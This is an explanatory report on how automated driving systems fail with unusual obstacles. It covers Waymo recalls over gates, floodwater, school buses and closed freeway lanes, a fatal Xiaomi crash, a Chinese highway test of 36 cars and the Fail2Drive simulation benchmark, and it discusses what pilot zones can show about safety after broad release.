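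This method handles thin objects poorly. Suppose ten pulses enter a cell that contains part of a chain, and two hit the chain while eight pass above or below it. The odds that the cell is occupied are multiplied by 10²/2⁸, or about 0.4, so the cell seems emptier than before. Engineers can use smaller cells or give more weight to echoes, but the latter also gives more weight to spray.

Similarly, engineers train a generic-obstacle detector on one broad category, such as anything that rises above the road surface, or have it flag whatever does not look like road. Neural networks can also estimate an occupancy grid from camera images. These networks still learn from examples, so they may do worse on shapes missing from their training data.

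To decide what to do, a car needs to know more than whether a space is occupied. Steam can fill cells that the car could safely drive through. Conversely, a freeway lane closed by cones is mostly empty, and a flooded road may have nothing above its surface, but the car should stay out of both. A car park gate is solid, but the car may have to approach it before it opens.

### Why greater sensitivity causes more false braking

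A generic detector responds to far more things than a detector with fixed categories, and most of them are harmless. Suppose that in 10,000 miles a car encounters one unfamiliar object that requires hard braking and 500 that don't, such as bags, puffs of steam and clumps of leaves. These figures are invented.

| Setting | Real obstacles detected | Harmless things that trigger braking | Correct braking events | False braking events |
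|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 90% | 2% | 0.90 | 10 |
| More sensitive | 99% | 10% | 0.99 | 50 |

The more sensitive setting cuts misses by 90%, but that is only 0.09 fewer per 10,000 miles. It also adds 40 false braking events over the same distance, or about 440 for each miss it prevents. Under the rule used to set the braking threshold, the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 440 times as harmful as a false braking event. That could be the case on a quiet street with children nearby but not on a busy freeway.

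The rarer an obstacle is, the more false alarms there are for each miss prevented. If the car met such an object once per 100,000 miles, and harmless things stayed as common, there would be ten times as many false alarms per prevented miss. Engineers can lower this ratio by training the detector on more kinds of bags and steam.

### Waymo's gates and chains

In May 2025, Waymo filed a recall for 1,212 vehicles after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers that most drivers would recognise at once. The collisions injured no one. The recall was Waymo's largest over unusual obstacles up to that time. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) reports that Waymo was then providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week.

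The chronology comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2022 to 25 April 2024 | Seven collisions that NHTSA later cited |
| 28 February to 11 December 2024 | Nine more collisions, which Waymo reported to NHTSA |
| 13 May 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 7 November 2024 | Waymo releases the corrected software |
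| 26 December 2024 | The whole fleet has the new software |
| 1 May 2025 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 12 May 2025 | Waymo files the recall |

The remedy was a software update, which every affected car had received more than four months before the filing. The last collision happened while Waymo was still rolling out the update, and the filing does not include that car's software version. Waymo wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, so some could still happen.

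Waymo also wrote that it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA began its investigation, and was already working on updates. By then the barriers were a known hazard in the terms of ISO 21448, so better methods for discovering unknown situations would not have helped with the later collisions. Waymo had to decide how quickly to fix the fault and whether to keep driving in the meantime. Waiting may have seemed acceptable because the collisions happened at low speed and injured no one.

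The filing attributes the collisions to the way the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". It does not give the number of collisions in each group, and the field for the cause is blank. Engineers would need better sensing or a different way of combining echoes if the lidar missed a thin chain, but they would need to change the response if the software detected a closed gate and predicted that it would open. Other developers could have learned much more from the sixteen collisions sorted by cause than they can from the total.

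### The Xiaomi crash at a roadworks site

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, in eastern China, and caught fire. The three university students in the car died. According to Shen, in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, the car was travelling at 116 kilometres per hour (72 miles per hour) with Xiaomi's highway driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed part of the road, so traffic had to cross into a lane on the opposite side. The car detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow.

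According to Xiaomi data reported by Carscoops, the driver took over about a second after the warning, steering left and applying 31% brake pressure, then 38% a second later. The logged times in Gizmochina (2025) place the impact one to three seconds after the takeover, or roughly two to four seconds after the warning. The car was still moving at about 97 kilometres per hour. The system had earlier issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the steering wheel (Fortune, 2025).

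The difference between two seconds and four is important because, at these speeds, the car would have covered about 60 metres in two seconds and 120 in four. A driver who reacts after one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 106 metres to stop from 116 kilometres per hour. With 120 metres, braking that hard might just have stopped the car. With 60 metres, the car would still have hit the barrier at about 90 kilometres per hour. If the software had braked that hard itself at the moment of the warning, the car would have hit the barrier at about 51 kilometres per hour after 60 metres. This rough calculation ignores the steering, which may have mattered a great deal.

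The software therefore did detect the obstacle, but late, and it slowed the car mildly while giving a warning that left the driver very little time. Gizmochina suggests that the system's inability to detect smaller obstacles such as cones may have contributed. That would explain the late warning, because cones normally stand well ahead of the barrier they protect. But the published data came from Xiaomi, and it does not show what the software detected or at what distance. The closure was an unusual arrangement of familiar things, with the correct route leading to the side of the road that a car normally has to avoid.

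### Thirty-six cars on a closed highway

Four months after the Xiaomi crash, Dongchedi, a Chinese car media platform, published a test with a similar scene. Its staff closed a real highway and ran driver-assistance systems through simulated accidents, with moving traffic nearby. In the night construction scene, roadworks forced the car to merge while a stationary truck on the shoulder stuck out into the open lane, according to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025). In another night scene, an unlit car stood across two lanes, and in a third, a dummy boar ran across the highway.

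The programme had 15 scenarios, six on the highway and nine on city roads. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that 36 models made 183 highway runs and passed 44 of them, or 24%. In the city, 26 models passed 103 of 233 runs, or 44%. Electrek's headline mentions 216 crashes, but 216 is the number of highway runs there would have been if every car had completed all six scenarios. In fact, 139 highway runs failed, and a run could fail without a violent crash.

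*Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that 47% of the cars avoided danger in the night scene with roadworks and a truck, well above the highway average. Only one car, a Tesla Model X, avoided the boar. The Model X and the Model 3 each passed five of the six highway scenarios, more than any other model, using cameras alone. The Model X's one failure was driving into a well-marked construction zone. A Leapmotor C10 drove into the back of the truck at night despite having lidar, which works in the dark.

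Some failures looked like poor decisions. Electrek describes many cars that swerved towards a neighbouring lane with traffic in it, returned to their own lane and then braked too late to stop. A Xiaomi SU7 began to brake for a stopped car, eased off for a few moments, braked again and hit it. Without the cars' internal logs, it is impossible to tell whether the software lost track of the obstacle or changed its plan.

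Each model had only one attempt per scenario, so the ranking is weak evidence about individual cars. A car that fails 19 out of 20 attempts would still have a 5% chance of passing a single one. Aito's M7 passed the truck scene, while its M9, which has the brand's most advanced system, failed. Repeating both runs might have reversed the result. The low pass rate across 183 runs is much stronger evidence that the cars on sale had trouble with unusual highway scenes.

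Bloggers raised a more serious objection, that speed and following distance varied between models. Some also suspected that the test drivers had intervened or that something had blocked the sensors. Different gaps make the comparison unfair if the testers chose them, because a car that starts closer has less room to stop, but if the software chose them, a short gap is part of its performance. Dongchedi replied that it had tested all the cars under standardised conditions, and that the results applied only to those scenarios.

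Carmakers responded more cautiously than bloggers did. The Huawei-backed alliance that includes Aito acknowledged the test but declined to comment, and a Tesla vice-president said rankings were not the focus. Elon Musk welcomed the result and said Tesla had achieved it without local training data. An executive at Voyah, which had no car in the test, said the test had exposed an industry-wide weakness in recognising non-standard obstacles.

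Some bloggers also argued that the scenes were too extreme to represent normal driving. That is a fair objection to treating the pass rates as accident rates, but a poor reason to leave out a night roadworks scene so soon after the Xiaomi crash. The test's larger omission was phantom braking. Its scenarios simulated accidents, so it did not penalize cars for braking at things like shadows. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China’s Toughest Test Yet* also points out that the test included no bad weather.

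### Familiar and altered routes in Fail2Drive

Repeating a scene with one change is a better way to find out what makes the software fail, and it is much easier in a simulator than on a closed highway. *Fail2Drive* contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. One route in each pair uses standard CARLA content. The other has the same location and traffic but one change, such as a strange obstacle, a car parked at an odd angle or a construction site with its warning sign removed. The altered routes cover 17 new types of scenario, and the rules forbid developers to train on them.

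Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving models with three random seeds each. Six of them (TCP, UniAD, Orion, HiP-AD, SimLingo and TransFuser++) drove from simulated sensor data, while PlanT 2.0 received the true positions of objects from the simulator. On average, the models successfully completed 63% of the familiar routes and 48% of the altered ones, a drop of 15 percentage points. The researchers report a drop of 22.8%, which is the average of the models' relative losses.

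A rule-based program with access to the simulator's ground-truth data succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them were solvable. But the researchers had extended that program to handle the new scenarios, so its score is not evidence that hand-written rules cope better with surprises.

The four strongest models did much worse on some kinds of change than on others. The table shows the average relative drop in a combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that falls when the car breaks rules or crashes.

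| What the altered route requires | Example | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that was rare in training | Waiting at a completely blocked road | 53.6% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | Passing an obstacle of a new kind | 33.6% |
| Slowing for something unfamiliar | Braking for an animal | 7.2% |
| Ignoring something harmless | Passing roadworks beside the road | 4.4% |

All three kinds of mistake occurred. With unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, the four models' combined scores fell to between 11 and 23 out of 100. In one example, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model drew no box around it. Lidar therefore doesn't guarantee that the software will treat every solid return as an obstacle. When cars were parked at unusual angles, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted the usual angle of parked cars in CARLA instead, though TransFuser++ sometimes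 steered clear anyway. At a blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle but still planned to continue at full speed, and hit it.

PlanT 2.0 gives the clearest evidence that perception was only part of the problem. The model had the objects' positions, yet its combined score fell by 69.5% on blocked roads. At one kind of construction site, removing the cones and leaving the large warning sign cut its score from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones but not to stay out of occupied space. It also swerved for a harmless mailbox on the centre line, positioned much like a cone. Because the model relies on the wrong cue, a more sensitive threshold would not stop it from avoiding the mailbox and hitting the real obstacle.

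The familiar route in the blocked-road pairs had no obstacle at all, so part of the drop may come from having to stop and wait for a minute. That is harder than driving along an empty road, whatever the obstacle looks like. The construction pairs are a fairer comparison because both routes require the car to get around a building site.

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not argue that their results transfer directly to real-world deployment. They say that robustness in CARLA is a prerequisite for robustness on the road but not enough to establish it. Calling it a prerequisite is reasonable for models trained in CARLA but too strong as a general rule, because in the model-car experiment, a network trained on real images failed one course only in simulation, for reasons that did not matter on the real track.

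The 15-point loss therefore cannot predict how often a commercial car will hit an unusual obstacle. But the paired routes show that a simulator can expose serious faults without lifelike images if engineers test the software on scenes it was not trained on. According to the researchers, existing CARLA benchmarks typically reuse the training scenarios, so a model can score well by repeating responses it learned in training, such as changing lanes when it detects cones.

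## What a pilot zone can and cannot show

A driving system can do well in a pilot zone partly because its operator chose roads and conditions that the system handles well. A pilot is not a random sample of driving, so its results apply elsewhere only to the extent that the driving there is similar.

### What the operator's choice leaves out

The choice differs widely between two California permits. In early 2022 Cruise got permission to charge for rides in San Francisco with a safety driver on board, under limits that California Globe reported. Waymo's permit now covers far more. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the operational design domain that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025.

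| Condition | Cruise, early 2022 | Waymo, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | San Francisco | Parts of Northern and Southern California |
| Roads | Public roads | All types, including freeways, rural roads and car parks |
| Speed | Below 30 miles per hour | All speed limits |
| Weather | No heavy rain or fog | All rain and fog, but no widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | All hours |
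| Safety driver | Required | Not required |

Under Cruise's limits, the cars would almost never have encountered a sunlit shadow or a school bus. They also had much less reason to brake for something far away. At 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared stops in 26 metres, while the car in the bridge example needed almost 130. The slower car's software can therefore wait until an object looks five times as wide before deciding whether to brake. A clean record at those hours and speeds would be almost no evidence about phantom braking on a sunny highway.

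Map quality and local customs also affect the results. Operators usually map a zone in detail before they remove the safety driver, so a pilot gives little evidence about roads where the map is old or wrong. Waymo writes that its staff study the nuances of driving in a new area and update the software before its cars drive there. This is sensible, but it means each city's results depend partly on the preparation for that city.

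Waymo's permit also sets only the outer limits on its driving. The company may restrict some or all of its cars by hour, weather, road feature or area whenever it chooses, so approval to drive in any fog doesn't show that the cars have driven many miles in fog.

The mix of conditions can matter more than the total mileage. Suppose a hypothetical system fails once per 10 million miles in ordinary driving and once per 10,000 miles on fast roads in torrential rain. If those rainy conditions make up 0.01% of the pilot's miles, the overall rate is about one failure per 9 million miles. If they make up 0.5% of the miles after release, the same software fails about once per 1.7 million miles, more than five times as often. A pilot of 1 million miles would include only 100 miles in those conditions, with about a 1% chance of a failure during them.

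### From a safe pilot to a safe release

It is tempting to reason that a system was safe in its pilot, so it will be safe on release. That follows only if all of these are true:

- The pilot covered enough miles to reveal the failures that matter.
- Conditions after release are similar to those in the pilot.
- The software stays the same.
- The people who help the cars, on board or remotely, remain as capable and as available.
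- Someone noticed the failures that happened during the pilot.

Mileage is the easiest of these to check. Under rules finalised in April 2026, the California DMV requires makers of all but heavy vehicles to test for at least 50,000 miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" before deployment. By the zero-event bound, 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below one per 17,000 miles. If 1% of those miles were in fog, the bound for fog would be one failure per 170 miles. The requirement can screen out very poor systems, but 50,000 miles is far too few to rule out rare failures.

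CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that heavy trucks need 1 million test miles, of which up to 400,000 may come from outside California if the operational design domain there was comparable. Someone still has to decide which differences matter. For example, two cities can have the same speed limits and annual rainfall but very different risks of flash flooding.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

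Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio, Texas, in late February 2026. Its zone lay between Interstate 10 and the Loop 410 ring road, according to San Antonio Express-News (2026). On 20 April, during heavy rain, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater that swept it into Salado Creek, Texas Public Radio (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that one of its cars detected floodwater that might be impassable on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, and continued at reduced speed. The company filed the recall in early May for 3,791 vehicles across all its cities, because on faster roads any of them might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

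Waymo applied an interim remedy on the day of the accident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This made cars less likely to encounter a flood but did not change how they would respond to one. In its acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy, then still in development, in an amended report.

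A month later, the interim remedy failed to keep Waymo's cars out of floodwater in Atlanta. An empty car got stuck on a flooded road on 20 May. A passenger in another car told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that it got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety at a flooded church. Waymo said that the streets had flooded before a flash flood advisory went out, although such alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding from a burst water main, which can happen on a dry day, when weather controls would not keep cars away.

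Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September, after updating its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). It is unclear whether this update is the final remedy that NHTSA asked Waymo to describe.

The new location probably explains why the failure appeared when it did. Waymo had only a few dozen cars in San Antonio. If 40 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they had covered roughly 300,000 miles by 20 April. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo's whole fleet had passed 100 million miles the previous July. If every mile had carried the same risk, the chance of the accident happening in San Antonio would have been less than 1%. The fleet's growing mileage is therefore a weaker explanation.

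The flood happened in San Antonio, but the fault was in the planner's response to it, which was the same in every city. Engineers may have chosen that response because most water on a road is shallow enough to drive through and stopping on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision, though the filing does not say whether the choice was deliberate. Either way, they could have found the fault in a simple simulator by giving the planner a correctly detected flood.

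### A software update and school buses

A pilot's results apply to the software version used in it, and operators change their software often. In mid-September 2025, Waymo broadly deployed a version it had first released on 20 August. Some cars running it stopped or slowed for a school bus, as the law requires, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

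NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's cars were already designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, but the problem appeared only when the new version changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. A test of either feature alone could easily have missed this.

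On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and along its left side while students were getting off. A media report about this led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo identified the cause that month and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, it decided to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

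When NHTSA opened the case, it considered earlier incidents very likely, partly because Waymo's cars had driven so many miles. If Waymo's account is right, most of those miles were irrelevant because the cars were running software without the fault. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the fleet drove about 17 million miles between mid-September and 14 November and received about one citation per 1.4 million miles. A pilot of 1 million miles with the new software would have had about an even chance of ending without a citation. A pilot in July, when schools are closed, would have encountered hardly any school buses.

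An old design choice and a new prediction method together explain the original fault. The new location had little to do with it, because cars passed buses in both Atlanta and Austin. The size of the fleet helped reveal the fault within weeks.

The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district counted 19, including five after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

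Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can issue a citation only if someone has seen or filmed the car.

### Help from people outside the car

At least one of the later violations involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, gives this preliminary account. Five other vehicles also passed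 the bus. Waymo's November update was meant to stop cars from moving on to clear the way, so it would not have prevented this mistake.

Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one of the calls, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

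Growth can make this problem worse even if a company hires enough assistants for ordinary days, and the company would not learn this from those days. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time, at random moments. With 100 cars, five assistants are enough more than 99.9% of the time. With 1,000 cars, 20 assistants are enough more than 99.8% of the time, so the larger service needs far fewer assistants per car. But if a power cut makes half the cars ask for help at once, each assistant has 10 cars to deal with in the smaller service and 25 in the larger one.

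San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion there, citing the power cut and fearing that stopped cars would block its trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, asked Waymo for its procedures for major disruptions. But it treated the cars' road safety as a matter for the DMV and approved the expansion in August 2026, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

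Operators also change how much remote help cars get. Waymo's remedy for a recall over freeway construction zones allowed more remote assistance for cars that enter one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). If those cars then perform better, some of the improvement is due to the remote staff, and it may not last if the fleet grows faster than the staff does.

### Failures that go uncounted

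Pilots can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. After Cruise began limited driverless service in San Francisco, the public reported that its cars were blocking streets. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, wrote that "no one anticipated" such obstructions.

The reports probably understated the problem. The Assembly's overview quotes a San Francisco agency explaining that most incidents happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and that many witnesses would not think of calling 911. Restricting a pilot to quiet hours protects the public but also leaves fewer people to report problems.

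The number of reported failures can therefore differ between cities even when the cars behave identically. The bus in the January case had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and a district without them would probably record fewer violations. Waymo's cars did not necessarily drive worse in Austin, which had 19 violations, than in Atlanta, which had six.

Phantom braking is even easier to miss, because a car that slows briefly and drives on may leave no witness. California's new rules partly address this by requiring companies to report hard braking, including what kind of object the software detected. A report is due when a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour slows by at least 3 metres per second and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The braking in the bridge example, at 3.5 metres per second squared,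 would not count. The requirement also applies only to vehicles operating under a testing permit, so the state will receive no such reports from vehicles operating under a deployment permit, even though rare false detections are most likely to appear during deployment.

### Why pilot zones are still useful

A small pilot limits how many people a fault can harm. In October 2021 a test car from the self-driving developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The software had treated a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location, and the driving system shut down less than three seconds before the crash. The resulting recall covered three vehicles. In thousands of cars, the same fault could have caused several crashes before anyone understood it.

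Operators of driverless fleets can also halt service quickly because they own the cars, whereas a carmaker cannot easily stop customers from driving theirs in the rain. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio accident. By 21 May it had stopped service in San Antonio, Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

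However, a quick halt usually depends on the operator agreeing to it. In December 2025, Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations that followed suggest that a temporary suspension during school-bus hours would have been better.

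Until April 2026, the California DMV could suspend or revoke a company's permit but could not impose a smaller restriction. After a series of incidents in August 2023, it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV can now order a company to reduce its fleet, area or hours, or to put a safety driver back in the car. These powers make a pilot much more useful as a safeguard, because the regulator can respond to an early warning without shutting down the service.

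### How well performance carries over to new cities

Waymo has expanded one area at a time. In 2022, its California deployment permit covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. It covered parts of Los Angeles from January 2024 and San José from March 2025, and the DMV added San Diego and Sacramento in November 2025. By January 2026, Waymo was giving more than 450,000 paid rides a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas.

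The company describes its technology as "highly transferable" but still validates it in each new area before removing the safety driver. Its published data show fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks where it operates. This is good evidence that ordinary driving skills carry over to new areas, since a system that worked only on familiar streets would probably not maintain that record across several states.

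A combined crash rate can still hide poor performance in a new city. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has one injury crash per million miles over 95 million miles in established cities, and two per million over 5 million miles in a new one. The combined rate is 1.05 per million, only 5% above the rate in the established cities, even though the new city's rate is twice as high. Measuring the new city's rate separately takes a long time. After 1 million miles there without an injury crash, the true rate could still be three times the rate in the established cities.

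Raw crash counts are not enough to compare safety between states. The Assembly's overview lists 1,352 reported crashes involving automated vehicles in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but these totals cover many companies and do not adjust for how far the vehicles drove in each state. A fair comparison would also need local crash rates for human drivers, because a road network with more fast junctions is more dangerous for everyone.

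Crash rates also leave out failures that do not cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so even accurate crash rates for Austin and Atlanta would not have revealed it.

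## How failures appear after broad release

After a broad release, one fault can affect many cars on the same night because they all run the same software. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a pilot program with a few cars, only one car might have done this, or none.

### What changes with scale

A large fleet encounters rare situations sooner because it drives more miles and in more kinds of places. By November 2026, Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Road crews in those areas close different kinds of junctions and ramps, so a car that handles closures in one area may not handle them in another.

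Customers also replace trained testers. A customer using driver assistance may be looking at a phone, and a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi cannot take the wheel, so customers prevent fewer failures than testers do. They also describe failures less precisely.

Companies also update their software often, and an update can put a new fault into every car, as happened with Waymo's school-bus fault.

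When cars run identical software, their failures can cluster even if the average rate stays the same. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a one-in-1,000 chance of entering a closed lane each night. If their errors are independent, an average of one car does so per night, and seven or more do so in one night about once in 33 years. But if one confusing closure triggers a fault in the software they share, every car that reaches that closure may drive into it. The fleet can then go weeks without an entry and have seven in one night.

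Because failures cluster this way, their number is a poor guide to how much engineers have learned. Waymo's 13 entries in April and May 2026 happened on only three dates, so they are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 13. A remedy that works for those closures may fail at the next one.

Cars with the same software also respond in the same way to an event that affects a whole city. During the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that these jams show why the industry should set a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Waiting in a lane for remote help becomes more dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at once, because they can block an ambulance.

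However, shared software makes repairs much faster. In June 2026, Waymo took 13 days to install a fix in all its driverless cars, and there is no comparable way to correct a bad habit in thousands of human drivers.

### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo began testing driverless cars on freeways in early 2024, with its employees as passengers. Public freeway rides began in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

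Before the public launch, an officer had to take over a Waymo on a closed freeway, Mountain View Voice reports. A grass fire had shut Interstate 280 in Woodside, California, late one August afternoon, and the highway patrol escorted some drivers the wrong way back to an exit. Police improvised the closure, which made it harder to handle than planned roadworks, so the incident is only weak evidence that Waymo should have expected trouble with cones.

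This table's events up to June 2026 come from Waymo's account in its NHTSA filing. Details of the later entries come mainly from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
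| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on recall 26E035, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs the remedy, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
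| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed for construction |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles |

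The DMV acted because Waymo's cars kept entering work zones with people and equipment in them. It called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 on 6 November, when a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while officers cleared debris.

The DMV cited an incident in which three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to 5 November, the day before Waymo's update, but the recall documents list three entries on 9 November. These may be the same three cars or different ones. Either way, the 9 November entries show that the update did not stop cars from entering closures.

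The DMV's restriction applies only in California and will last until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. Waymo chose to extend the pause to its other freeway areas, but still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. At the end of November, recall 26E086 had no final remedy, and Waymo was keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

There is little evidence of how light or dark it was during these entries. Waymo's filing for the first recall gives dates but no times of day, and news reports of the second recall give no times either. The best evidence of a night-time entry is a post by Elliot Slade, a passenger whose ride was probably one of the seven on 18 May: "tonight we took the freeway and the road was closed" (SFist, 2026). Even if most entries happened at night, darkness alone would be a weak explanation, because warning lights and reflective cones stand out in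 the dark and Waymo's cars have lidar.

### Missing a closure or giving it too little weight

Recall 26E035 covers two faults that can put a car in a closed lane. The software either does not recognise the closure, or recognises it but gives more weight to avoiding something else, such as a vehicle alongside.

In simplified form, the planner enters the lane if

*q* × K < B,

where *q* is the probability it gives to the lane being closed, K is the cost it assigns to driving in a closed lane, and B is the cost of the alternative, such as braking hard or squeezing into traffic. In this invented example, B is 8.

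| Situation | *q* | K | *q* × K | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses a closure | 5% | 100 | 5 | Enters the lane |
| The software recognises a closure but gives it too little weight | 95% | 5 | 4.75 | Enters the lane |
| The software recognises a closure and weighs it properly | 95% | 100 | 95 | Stays out |
| A few stray cones stand beside an open lane | 10% | 100 | 10 | Brakes needlessly |

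Better recognition would not keep the second car out, because even complete certainty would raise *q* × K only to 5. Raising K would help the first car only if Waymo raised it so far that faint suspicions of a closure also triggered braking. As the last row shows, raising K to keep cars out of closed lanes can cause phantom braking in open ones.

In its filing, Waymo says the Phoenix entries happened because the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs. It attributes the Bay Area entries to wrong priority "and/or" failure to recognise the construction zone, but does not specify which cause or causes applied to each of the seven cars.

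Slade's account contains signs of both faults. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Slade says the car first tried to merge into other lanes and then drove through the cones. This fits a planner that could not find a gap in traffic and rated the closed lane as the safer option. But Slade also says the car sped up immediately afterwards, which suggests it did not recognise the construction zone even from inside.

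Engineers could use a simple simulator that fills the next lane with traffic to test for the priority fault, but not the recognition fault. Waymo has not published what its simulations of closures included.

Lane closures are a daily feature of American freeways, as TNW points out, so the failures are hard to excuse as edge cases. TNW also argues that a service unable to detect closures reliably was not ready for freeways. That depends on how many closures the cars handled correctly, which Waymo has not published. If the cars encountered 10,000 closures before the May pause, they entered about one in 770. A failure rate that low would be easy to miss in a short test, but it might still be too high where people are working on foot.

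### Why the June remedy did not prevent the autumn entries

The June remedy addressed both faults. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones and its ability to identify planned roadworks in advance. Yet Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least 11 times between 1 October and 9 November.

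One possible reason is that the remedy was too narrow. The June recall concerns construction zones, while the November recall concerns closed lanes, and crews also close lanes for crashes or debris. Software designed to detect roadworks could miss a lane closed by a few cones and a patrol car. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the three lanes entered on 9 November were closed for construction.

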